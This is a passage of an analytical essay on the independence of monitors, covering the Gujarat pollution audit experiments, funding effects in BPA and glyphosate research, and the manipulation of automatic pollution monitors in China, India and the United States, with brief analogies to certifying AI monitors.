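A second experiment in the same state suggests that extra inspections alone reduce pollution less than honest audits do. The researchers had the regulator's own teams inspect some plants more often, 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4. Citations more than doubled, but pollution fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimates from the two experiments are too imprecise to prove that honest audits work better, but they suggest that a monitor changes little unless its findings lead to penalties.

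The researchers estimate that the better audits and the back-checks would cost about $580 more per plant each year. They value the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the charges that China and Colombia levy on the same pollutants. They call both figures tentative and do not rule out that the reform left society no better off.

### What the package hides

The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they were paid, whether anyone checked their work and, in the second year, whether they earned more for accuracy. No group of plants received just one of these changes. The 80% reduction in false reports of compliance is therefore an effect of the whole package, and we can't tell how much of it came from changing the payer. The figure also includes the effect of the accuracy bonus, because back-checks of control plants took place only once the bonus was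 in force.

Auditors at treatment plants received 45,000 rupees for work that cost about 40,000, while those at control plants received about 24,000. Duflo and colleagues argue that a higher fee alone would have changed nothing, because an auditor could pocket the difference. That is plausible, but an auditor who can't afford to take samples can't report honestly either, so the higher fee may have been necessary for the other changes to work.

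The researchers can largely rule out the explanation that treatment plants simply got better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditors worked in both groups. Over both years, the researchers found that the same auditor reported pollution 0.13 standard deviations higher at treatment plants, slightly more than the 0.10 they found when they didn't restrict the comparison to the same auditor. The comparison against back-checks also shows an improvement, of 0.15, but the sample is small and that result alone could be chance.

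The same auditors with the same equipment therefore gave different answers depending on the terms of their work. So an AI monitoring vendor's good record with one client is weak evidence of the settings it uses for another client that has more control.

The timing of the bonus allows a rougher separation of its effect from that of the rest of the package. Auditors at plants in the treatment group were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, when pay was flat and the penalties for inaccuracy were vague, so the rest of the package had some effect without the bonus. When the bonus arrived, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But this estimate depends on having the trend right, and the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant also rose, by 7 percentage points, when more honest reporting should have lowered it. The researchers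 suspect that the trend is a poor guide for that measure. I would treat the bonus as promising but unproven.

A model in the 2012 draft suggests how the parts might depend on one another. An auditor who lies risks losing all future business, but also gains a reputation for leniency that attracts clients. The extra payment a plant must offer for a false report is

q × V − L,

where q is the chance that someone exposes the lie, V is the future business the auditor would lose, and L is the extra business that leniency brings.

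Suppose, using invented figures, that V is 100,000 rupees, L is 10,000 and the fine when an auditor honestly reports high pollution is 15,000. If q is 5%, the extra payment is −5,000 rupees, so a false report is cheaper than an honest one. A plant that can't clean up for less than the fine will keep buying false reports until q passes 25%. If the auditor is randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee, the plant can't offer an extra payment, and the auditor tells the truth once q × V exceeds L, which happens when q passes 10%. In this example, a 20% chance of exposure would stop the false reports only if combined with random assignment and a fixed fee.

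If random assignment became permanent, a reputation for leniency would bring in no business, and L would fall towards zero. The auditor would then have no reason to lie, but without back-checks it would also have no reason to take samples. The model also leaves out bribes, which a plant could still offer to an assigned auditor. Back-checkers can take bribes too, and Duflo and colleagues warn that rarer checks with harsher penalties would make bribing them more tempting.

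The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the control arrangement a straw man, since independent auditors would unsurprisingly do better than ones the factory picks. But that arrangement was the law in Gujarat, and similar ones are common elsewhere. A more useful criticism is that the experiment never tried a cheaper reform, such as adding back-checks while factories still chose their auditors.

### Why competition can make monitors worse

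Competition usually improves a product because sellers have to give buyers what they want. A polluting plant wants a clean report, so competition among auditors can produce more clean reports at lower prices. This can happen even when the monitors are honest, as in the earlier example of the seven gas-measuring systems.

Vehicle emissions tests in the United States offer evidence on a much larger scale. The car's owner picks the testing station and wants to pass, while other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. A station with no rivals nearby can fail a car without losing the customer, because the owner has nowhere else to go.

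This was not an experiment, so stations in crowded markets may differ in other ways that affect how many cars pass. But stations lost customers after failed tests, as one would expect if drivers shop for leniency. Bennett and colleagues argue that the pressure is greatest where rules restrict prices, because stations that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency. The Gujarat experiment fixed auditors' fees and also stopped factories from choosing their auditors. A regulator that fixed the fee but still let the monitored party choose the vendor could make monitors more lenient.

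Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies had more business at stake.

Competition does not always favour lenient auditors. Even among the control plants in Gujarat, auditors who were one standard deviation more accurate charged about 14,600 rupees more per audit. Some plants evidently valued a credible auditor, perhaps because they had little to hide. Competition should also work better when the people who rely on a monitor's findings choose the monitor, as investors do when they pay for ratings.

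### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme that the court had created. The reform took effect in January 2015. That March, the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the choice, according to J-PAL. In April 2020, the board was still telling industries that it would allot auditors "through randomization", according to an order in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

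Sources differ on how the auditors are paid. The researchers' grant report, on Grantome, says that Gujarat began central payment of all third-party pollution audits. 3ie and J-PAL describe only a fixed fee, which the plants pay. Fixing the fee and having someone else choose the auditor removes much of the plant's influence, but a plant that pays the auditor directly can still pay late or offer something extra.

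The board did not keep the back-checks when it turned the experiment into policy. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The board had also not approved the bonus for accuracy.

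Without back-checks, the board cannot tell whether the auditors have stayed accurate, and the little outside evidence is discouraging. CAG's *Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. The auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' automatic sensors. Only six reports calculated total emissions, and five of those were wrong because the auditors had not converted the units. The public could not see any of the reports.

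The chapter doesn't report whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high, so the mismatches are not evidence of leniency. The review also covered power stations, refineries and other industries, whereas the experiment dealt mainly with small textile plants. But the review shows that an auditor can be independent of the plant and still do poor work that nobody corrects. The board was poorly placed to correct such work, with 105 of its 513 posts vacant in 2021 and nearly 31,000 industrial sites to supervise.

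Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the Gujarat scheme but changed nothing, and as of 2019 their factories still certified their own compliance once a year. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) brought random assignment into national law when it issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines and require auditors to keep information about a project confidential. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

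The rules are also unclear about who picks the auditor. One provision requires random assignment, but another lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. If the guidelines let companies use the second provision for audits the law requires, companies will be able to choose their own auditors again.

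## Company-funded studies of chemical safety

The auditors in Gujarat gave factories clean reports by writing down false numbers. A company that pays for a laboratory study can influence the result earlier, through the choice of animals, doses and organs to examine, even if every number in the report is genuine.

One example is bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use to make polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans. Small amounts leach into food, and chemists have known since 1936 that BPA imitates the hormone oestrogen. The dispute is over whether it does harm at low doses, meaning doses below those that toxicologists traditionally test.

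### Eleven studies with the same answer

*An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted 115 animal studies of BPA at low doses published by the end of 2004. Of the 104 that governments funded, 94 reported a significant effect, while none of the 11 that the chemical industry funded did.

If funding made no difference, the probability that all 11 industry studies would be among the 21 that found no effect is about one in two billion, so luck can't explain the contrast. But the count may exaggerate it in other ways. A study could count as positive because of one measurement among many, and a researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one effect even if none exists. University scientists may also have little reason to publish a study that found no effect, while a company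 defending a chemical wants that result. Frederick vom Saal was not neutral in counting the studies, because his own laboratory had started the controversy.

These objections help explain why so many government-funded studies were positive, but they explain less well why no industry study was, since industry studies should also produce some false positives.

The American Plastics Council paid for a review that reached the opposite conclusion and called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak". Vom Saal and Hughes (2006) point out in *Bisphenol A* that the review covered only 19 studies. One of the review's authors was a C. Hughes, apparently the same Hughes who later worked with vom Saal to count the remaining studies.

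### The choice of rat

Critics of the industry's studies argue that many of them could not have detected an oestrogen. One influential 2002 study used the CD Sprague-Dawley rat. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) write in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that this strain shows the relevant effects only at very high doses of ethinylestradiol, the synthetic oestrogen in contraceptive pills. They put the minimum at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, more than 100 times what a woman on the pill takes.

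Breeders may have caused this by accident. They had selected the strain for resistance to arsenic trioxide, a poison used in insecticides, according to a letter described in Discover's *Is One Very Tough Rat a Very Big Risk to Human Health?* A company did not have to seek out such a rat, because laboratories already used it more than any other strain for the US Environmental Protection Agency's guideline studies, according to a white paper on the EPA's website. The agency's guidelines advised against strains that have few young. The white paper also notes that sensitivity varies with the chemical and the effect under study, so calling a strain insensitive in general is too simple.

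A laboratory can check whether its animals respond by including a positive control, a group that receives a substance with a known effect. The 2002 study had no positive control. Two 1999 industry studies of mice gave one group diethylstilbestrol (DES), a potent synthetic oestrogen, but it had no effect either. According to *Large effects from small exposures* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006), the untreated mice in one of these studies already had enlarged prostates, as if some unknown oestrogen had contaminated the whole experiment. Neither article clearly identified the DES group as a positive control, although a plastics trade body had called it one at a press conference in 1998.

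Vom Saal and Welshons also cite a US government panel that compared the studies that included DES. Each study found an effect from both BPA and DES or from neither. One would expect this pattern if the sensitivity of the test determined the result.

Plastics manufacturers replied that large government studies had also found no harm at realistic doses. Industry scientists later ran a mouse study in which the positive control, the natural hormone oestradiol, worked, but only at high doses. Myers and colleagues took this as a sign that this test was insensitive too. That criticism looks weaker if, as vom Saal and Welshons themselves remarked, only about 3% of swallowed oestradiol gets through the gut, because any animal would then need a high dose.

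In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Food Safety Authority relied mainly on a few of the industry's studies because those studies followed good laboratory practice, a set of rules on record-keeping, equipment and animal care. The FDA had introduced these rules in 1978 after an investigation of commercial laboratories, one of which had doctored its data. The rules make it harder to invent readings, but as Myers and colleagues point out, they don't specify how sensitive a test must be. A certificate for an AI monitor would have the same gap if it covered the monitor's records and maintenance but not the events it misses.

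### The government's own study

The US government tried to narrow the dispute with the CLARITY-BPA programme. An FDA laboratory ran a two-year "core" study of rats and sent animals and tissue to 14 university groups, who did not know which animals had received which dose. University researchers also helped set the protocol, according to *Consortium-Based Science* (Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues, 2012).

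Rats in the core study received between 2.5 and 25,000 micrograms of BPA per kilogram a day, and two further groups received ethinylestradiol. In its 2018 report, the National Toxicology Program found that 0.5 micrograms of ethinylestradiol had clear effects in females, including more mammary tumours. Critics said a CD rat needed a hundred times that dose, although the rats in this study came from the FDA's own colony. BPA had no consistent effects below the highest dose, at which it may have caused some changes in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland.

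It was harder to dismiss the tumours in females that received BPA only until weaning. Of those on the lowest dose, 22% developed a malignant mammary tumour, compared with 6% of untreated rats. The programme doubted that BPA was the cause, because neither the higher doses nor lifelong treatment produced the same increase. But the laboratory lacked space for an ethinylestradiol group in this part of the study, so there was no positive control to help interpret the result.

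Much of the dispute depends on whether larger doses of a hormone must have larger effects. Vom Saal and Welshons estimate that BPA is typically 100 to 1,000 times weaker than DES. If ethinylestradiol is about as potent as DES, rats that respond to 0.5 micrograms of it should respond to between 50 and 500 micrograms of BPA. The core study found no clear pattern even at 2,500 micrograms. The critics reply that some hormonal effects rise with the dose and then fall, as they found for prostate size in mice. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a real effect at one low dose then looks much like a false positive.

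Each side cites CLARITY in its favour. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), who work for the consultancy Exponent and the plastics manufacturer Covestro, conclude in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* that even the highest dose did no harm. By contrast, *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* points to effects of the lowest dose on the brain, prostate, heart and other organs across the core and university studies. The FDA's role is also in dispute. EHN's *Exposed* reports that the agency insisted on an insensitive type of rat, and that a preliminary study showed signs of BPA contamination, which could hide differences between treated and untreated animals.

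Regulators also disagree about BPA. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. In December 2024 the European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, according to EFSA's *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols*. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still consider current exposure safe, as Badding and colleagues note. Public funding and a shared set of animals did not end the disagreement, but they shifted it from whose experiment to believe to how to interpret a single experiment.

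### A review that the company helped to write

The case of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, concerns who wrote a conclusion rather than how an experiment was designed. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which an employee of Monsanto, which made Roundup, proposed that the company write a new paper and said outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

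The journal retracted the review in late November 2025, though Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) dates the decision to 5 December. The editor, Martin van den Berg, objected mainly that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being listed as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies even though other studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

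The email led to a retraction only after eight years. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that no complaint had reached him directly until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, wrote to the journal in July 2025. He and his colleagues then finished their investigation within a month.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's help. A group of 66 scientists has called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that later reviewers who did see them reached the same conclusion. Williams's college looked into the ghostwriting allegation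 in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rules.

These are fair points about the science, but some of the support for them is less independent than it sounds. A signatory of the editorial led one of the later reviews, and Williams himself led another. In 2018, three glyphosate papers that Williams co-authored received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. Borgert and colleagues also complain that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to lawsuits against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research.

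The email is strong evidence of hidden company involvement, but it cannot show that the review was wrong. Regulators can partly avoid the problem by going back to the original studies. The EPA's next glyphosate assessment will not rely on the retracted paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

### Measuring the funding effect

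A funding effect is a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it concluded. The best measurements of it come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined evidence from 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

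*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides another comparison, covering 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The table lists both comparisons alongside the BPA count.

| Studies | Result that suits the company | Company-funded | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA at low doses, to 2004 | No significant effect | 11 of 11 | 10 of 104, government-funded | 10.4 |
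| Most-cited trials, 2019–2022 | Favours the sponsor's product | 279 of 303 | 85 of 106, mixed funding | 1.15 |
| Drugs and devices (Cochrane) | Product works | – | Other sponsors | 1.27 |

The BPA ratio is far larger than the other two, so it is a poor guide to the usual size of a funding effect. The medical ratios may not apply to chemicals either, because a drug company has to show an effect, while a chemical company usually hopes to find none. But the direction of the bias appears to be similar. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reports that funding by chemical, tobacco and food companies also biases human studies towards the sponsor, even after researchers adjust for other biases in the methods.

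A funding effect can arise without bias. A drug company might pay for large trials only when earlier results look promising, and its trials would then succeed more often even if everyone ran them impartially.

### Where the influence enters

The main cause seems to be something that standard checks for bias mostly miss, rather than poor technique. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these checks, and the sponsored studies did better at concealing which patients received which treatment.

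Companies can shape the evidence first by choosing which questions to fund. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study which found that food companies sponsored far more research on lack of exercise (40% of projects) than on highly processed food (10%) as a cause of conditions such as obesity. Even if every project was sound, the overall picture could be misleading. A plant can create a similar problem by buying an excellent monitor for a pollutant it hardly emits.

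A study's design can also favor its sponsor. The use of the CD rat is one example, and drug trials offer another. Most industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A new drug can look good in such a trial without being better than a competitor's.

There is less direct evidence about analysis, because outsiders seldom see what other analyses a company tried. Researchers have found discrepancies between published reports and the corresponding trial protocols and internal company documents. Interpretation is easier to check, since readers can compare a paper's results with its conclusions. Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83).

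Non-publication is the hardest to measure. In one of the 1999 mouse studies, the researchers planned to examine the animals at six months of age. According to vom Saal and Welshons, they killed the first set, reported no results from it, and examined a new set at three months without explaining why. There may have been an innocent reason, but readers of the published article would not have known that anything needed explaining.

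### Four safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and it lets researchers measure the funding effect, but it does little to correct it. The 2000 glyphosate review thanked Monsanto's scientists for their support, and EFSA's reviewers found its declaration of interest clear, according to Borgert and colleagues. These statements told readers about the conflict of interest but not who wrote the text. Kaurov and Oreskes found that researchers and policymakers kept citing the review without criticism even after the email became public.

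Registration, which requires researchers to file their plan before the study starts, would have exposed the switch from six-month-old to three-month-old mice. It would not have helped with the CD rat, because a company could have openly registered its plan to use that animal. Among the most-cited trials, those with a public protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as those without one (90% and 84%, a difference that could be chance). This is only indirect evidence about registration, because researchers can publish a protocol after they know the results.

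When a study's data are open, outsiders can rerun the analysis, as they did for an industry-linked study of eagles at wind farms. The National Toxicology Program put the results for every animal in the CLARITY core study online, so anyone can check a disputed tumour count. But reanalysis cannot reveal an effect that the animals were unable to show. Only five of the 409 most-cited trials simply made their data available, too few to tell whether sharing data changes what sponsors report.

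Joint funding by government and industry can limit company influence earlier, when the question and design are chosen, if independent experts select the studies, as they do at the Health Effects Institute. Among the most-cited trials, 80% of those with mixed funding favoured the company's product, compared with 92% of those funded by industry alone. This is weak evidence for mixing funders, and the difference may arise because companies pay the whole cost of trials they expect to favour their products. A fairer test would compare the institute's studies with company-funded and government-funded studies of the same pollutants.

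Unlike these four safeguards, a positive control directly tests whether a study could have found harm, no matter who paid for the study. It requires more money and animals, which is why CLARITY did not use one for the rats treated only until weaning.

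## Automatic pollution monitors in China, India and the United States

India began to require automatic pollution monitors partly because reports from laboratories hired by the factories had little credibility, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Continuous Emission Monitoring System*. An instrument isn't under pressure to keep a client, as the auditors in Gujarat were, but the plant could still influence its readings. In China and India, the plant usually buys, calibrates and maintains the instrument and passes on the readings.

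### How a smokestack monitor works

A continuous emission monitoring system measures the pollutants in a chimney around the clock. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the plants in one large trial in the Gujarati city of Surat bought triboelectric dust sensors, which cost 200,000 to 300,000 rupees (about $2,800 to $4,200). Particles that pass a metal probe leave a small electric charge on it, and the sensor measures the current. The monitor needs a calibration factor to convert the current into a weight of dust. To calculate this factor, a laboratory draws gas from the chimney through a filter, weighs the dust and compares the weight with the sensor's signal at the time.

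Suppose the laboratory finds 300 milligrams of dust per cubic metre while the sensor's signal is 60 units, so the correct calibration factor is 5. If someone enters 2.5 instead, the monitor will report 150 milligrams, which is India's usual limit. It will also halve every later reading without further falsification.

Plants in Surat ended up with calibration factors that were too low. Vendors usually calibrated the sensors on site, and the plants paid for the work. In 2017 the Gujarat Pollution Control Board noticed that the sensors consistently gave lower readings than its earlier inspections had suggested. It arranged independent calibrations, which produced very different factors and much higher emissions readings. Greenstone and colleagues don't establish whether anyone cheated, but careless errors should have made some readings too high as well as others too low.

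The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2018) warned that plants had not sealed their analysers properly, so someone could change the calibration factor after the test. It also found dust on the probes and badly placed sampling ports. Most plants said they couldn't vary their output during calibration, although the rules required tests at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of capacity. A factor measured at one level of output may be wrong at another. According to the Centre for Science and Environment, many older Indian instruments also had no built-in way to check their readings against clean gas and a known concentration.

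Direct data transfer makes it harder for a plant to edit a reading on its way to the regulator. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, regulators ordered plants in Gujarat to send their readings to the state and national pollution boards simultaneously by March 2015. This does not correct a wrong factor, because both boards receive the same wrong number.

Continuous monitoring makes it harder for a plant to cut its emissions only while it is being tested. EPIC's *Polluting Plant Strategically Reduces Emissions When Being Tested* (2018) charts a plant that did this during a manual test, in which the readings averaged 111 milligrams per cubic metre. A monitor that runs all year also records emissions on the other days, provided it stays on.

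### Chinese power plants and the view from space

Since 2007 China has required many large polluters to install and operate their own continuous monitors. In July 2014 it cut the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in populous, badly polluted "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' hourly readings with measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants cannot alter.

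A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air below it, whatever the source, so the researchers concentrated on 35 fairly isolated plants. Each accounted for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres of it. They measured changes in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

Outside the key regions, the plants' monitors showed a fall of 32.5 log points (about 28%) after the deadline, and the satellite showed a fall of 20.8 (about 19%). In the key regions, the monitors showed a larger fall of 50.9 log points (about 40%), but the satellite showed no change. If the ratio between the two had been the same as elsewhere, the satellite would have shown a fall of about 33 log points. The margin of error on the satellite estimate was about 20 log points.

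Karplus and colleagues checked some innocent explanations for the gap. Nearby factories might have polluted more and hidden the improvement, but those factories' own monitors showed no significant change. Winter heating didn't explain the gap either. A plant could have shifted production to units without monitors, in which case every reading might be correct and the total still misleading.

The data also contained suspicious gaps. Plants sometimes reported that their pollution controls had broken down, and their readings then disappeared for 19 days on average. Reported compliance improved greatly after these gaps in the key regions but hardly changed elsewhere. A plant that used the time to repair its equipment would show the same improvement, so the gaps are only a hint of manipulation. But the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit,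 so plants that exceeded the limit had a reason to falsify their readings.

The comparison in the key regions also depends on few plants. These regions supplied 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which implies only seven or eight plants, too few for a reliable margin of error. When the stricter limit took effect there, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100% to about 50%, so many plants were reporting their own violations rather than the compliance the government wanted. Most likely, some plants understated their emissions when honest compliance became expensive, while many others did not.

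### When the government is the interested party

When the government pays for a monitor, the plant being measured doesn't have to, but the government may also have a stake in the results. Chinese cities ran the stations that measured their air, and since 2005 the central government has partly judged city leaders on environmental targets. A mayor might therefore win promotion by reporting clean air, without closing a factory.

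The central government then automated the stations, city by city. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after each changeover. Reported PM10, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had been about 26% too low.

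Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped on so many different changeover days. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and where the air was dirtier. A new type of instrument might read higher for technical reasons, but that shouldn't depend on how rich a city is. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had left residents less worried than they should have been.

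Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that real-time city monitors also reduced pollution, because they led officials to penalise more local polluters and choose their targets better.

But officials soon found ways to lower the monitors' readings. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low (Fisman, Wang and Ye, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, 2026).

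In 2016 China's central government responded by selecting six private firms to run nearly 1,500 monitoring stations, assigning each city to one of them and paying the operating costs itself. This was close to a central pool, because cities could no longer choose, pay or dismiss the firms that monitored them.

City and county environmental bureaus could still give the firms other work, because they also buy equipment and services for their own local monitoring, which all six firms sell. Fisman and colleagues looked at pairs of cities and firms that did business with each other at some point between 2015 and 2018. Before the reform, the city in a pair gave the firm a contract in 12.5% of quarters. After the reform, the chance of a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's stations than for the other five.

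Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations' readings fell by between 3% and 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates of fine particles around the same stations did not change significantly. Penalties for air pollution also became less common among factories within 15 kilometres of a station, where smoke can affect the readings, than among factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for water and noise pollution did not change in this way. The extra contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion. The effect largely disappeared among secretaries aged 58.

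The satellite comparison doesn't settle the question, because the satellite estimates follow the ground readings only loosely and might barely have registered a real improvement of 4%. Cities also chose when to sign the contracts, and those that signed were larger and more polluted. Still, the timing, the penalties and the age pattern all fit an exchange of favours, and I find it hard to think of another explanation that covers all three. An ordinary public contract seems to have served as the bribe described in Laffont and Tirole's model.

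So a central pool that assigns and pays the monitor may not be enough if the monitored party can still hire the monitor for other work. The central government could have banned such contracts, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding, since local governments are natural customers for companies that sell monitoring equipment.

### Air on the days between samples

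American local governments have faced a similar temptation. The Environmental Protection Agency judges whether each county meets national air quality standards. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. To save money, the agency let many stations measure particles only once every six days. It estimated in 1993 that a station on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement.

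The agency publishes the schedule a year in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near stations on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost zero after a spell of clean air.

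There was no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a station closed. This is good evidence that the monitoring schedule caused it, since neither weather nor traffic runs on a six-day cycle. It is less clear who was responsible. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less. That suggests local governments played some part, but the warnings may not explain the whole gap.

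Even if every reading is accurate, a station that measures only one day in six will report an average about 6% too low if pollution is 7% lower on that day. The error is small, but it occurs in the counties where a small error can decide whether they pass. Measuring daily would remove it for about $20,000 more per station at the 1993 prices.

Even a daily schedule helps only if the monitor is running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether stations skipped measurements when local officials expected bad air, using the officials' own forecast-based pollution alerts. A station in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on alert days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of stations with a similar pattern. As with the gaps in the Chinese data, if a regulator ignores missing readings, whoever controls a monitor can benefit from switching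 it off when pollution is high.

### Sensors good enough to trade on

Surat has gone furthest in dealing with missing readings, and it did so while plants continued to buy their own sensors. In its first attempt, the pollution board told a randomly chosen group of plants to install sensors and send in their data years before the others. By mid-2019, 97% of the early group's working plants were connected and none of the late group's were, but Greenstone and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' emissions.

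The estimate was imprecise. Chimney samples averaged 185 milligrams per cubic metre, and the early group's were about 20 lower, give or take 56. Some plants in the late group had also installed sensors, which could have changed their behaviour. A simpler reason to expect little effect was that the board could not legally punish a plant based on a sensor reading. A plant had to be among the five worst for four weeks in a row before an inspector came to take a sample that could be used to punish it.

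The board changed this in 2019 by launching the world's first market in particulate pollution. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 162 of 318 coal-burning plants to the market and left the rest under the old rules. A plant in the market needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates that its sensor recorded. The board gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. It initially capped the plants' combined emissions at 280 tons a month and later lowered the cap to 170.

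Sensor readings were now worth money, so the board needed a rule for missing ones. It filled each gap with an assumed level of emissions, which became more punitive as the share of missing data rose. It did this whatever the reason for the gap, even a power cut.

A milder rule would not have been enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant emits 40 kilograms of dust on each of 20 ordinary days and 100 kilograms on each of 10 dirty days, or 1,800 kilograms in all. If the plant switches its sensor off on the dirty days and the regulator ignores the gaps, it needs permits for only 800 kilograms. If the regulator fills the gaps with the plant's ordinary-day average, it needs permits for 1,200 kilograms, still 600 less than it emitted. Switching off the sensor stops benefiting the plant only if the regulator assumes at least 100 kilograms for each missing day.

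Plants also had to pay a deposit, 200,000 rupees in most cases, from which the board could take fines. The fine for each kilogram emitted without a permit was 200 rupees, twice the maximum price of a permit. In the first period, bids for permits averaged less than 13 rupees, so buying a permit was far cheaper than paying the fine. The board fined a couple of plants early on, which showed that it meant to apply the rules.

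Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of plants had met the ordinary limits at the start. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a dirty plant can comply with a market by buying more permits. Emissions are a better measure of success, and plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than control plants, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. They used a neutral rule because control plants had more gaps, and the board's punitive rule would have exaggerated those plants' emissions. The market also cut the running costs of pollution control by an estimated 11% at a given level of emissions.

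My main doubt about the 20% to 30% figure is that it comes from the plants' own sensors. A low reading saved money for a plant in the market but not for a control plant, so the market may have given plants more reason to tamper as well as to clean up. In the earlier trial, sensor readings had correlated well with manual samples, and Greenstone and colleagues took this as a sign that the sensors were reliable. But correlation cannot reveal a wrong calibration factor, because a sensor that halves every reading still rises and falls with the true level. Surprise samples from the chimneys of both groups would be a stronger check.

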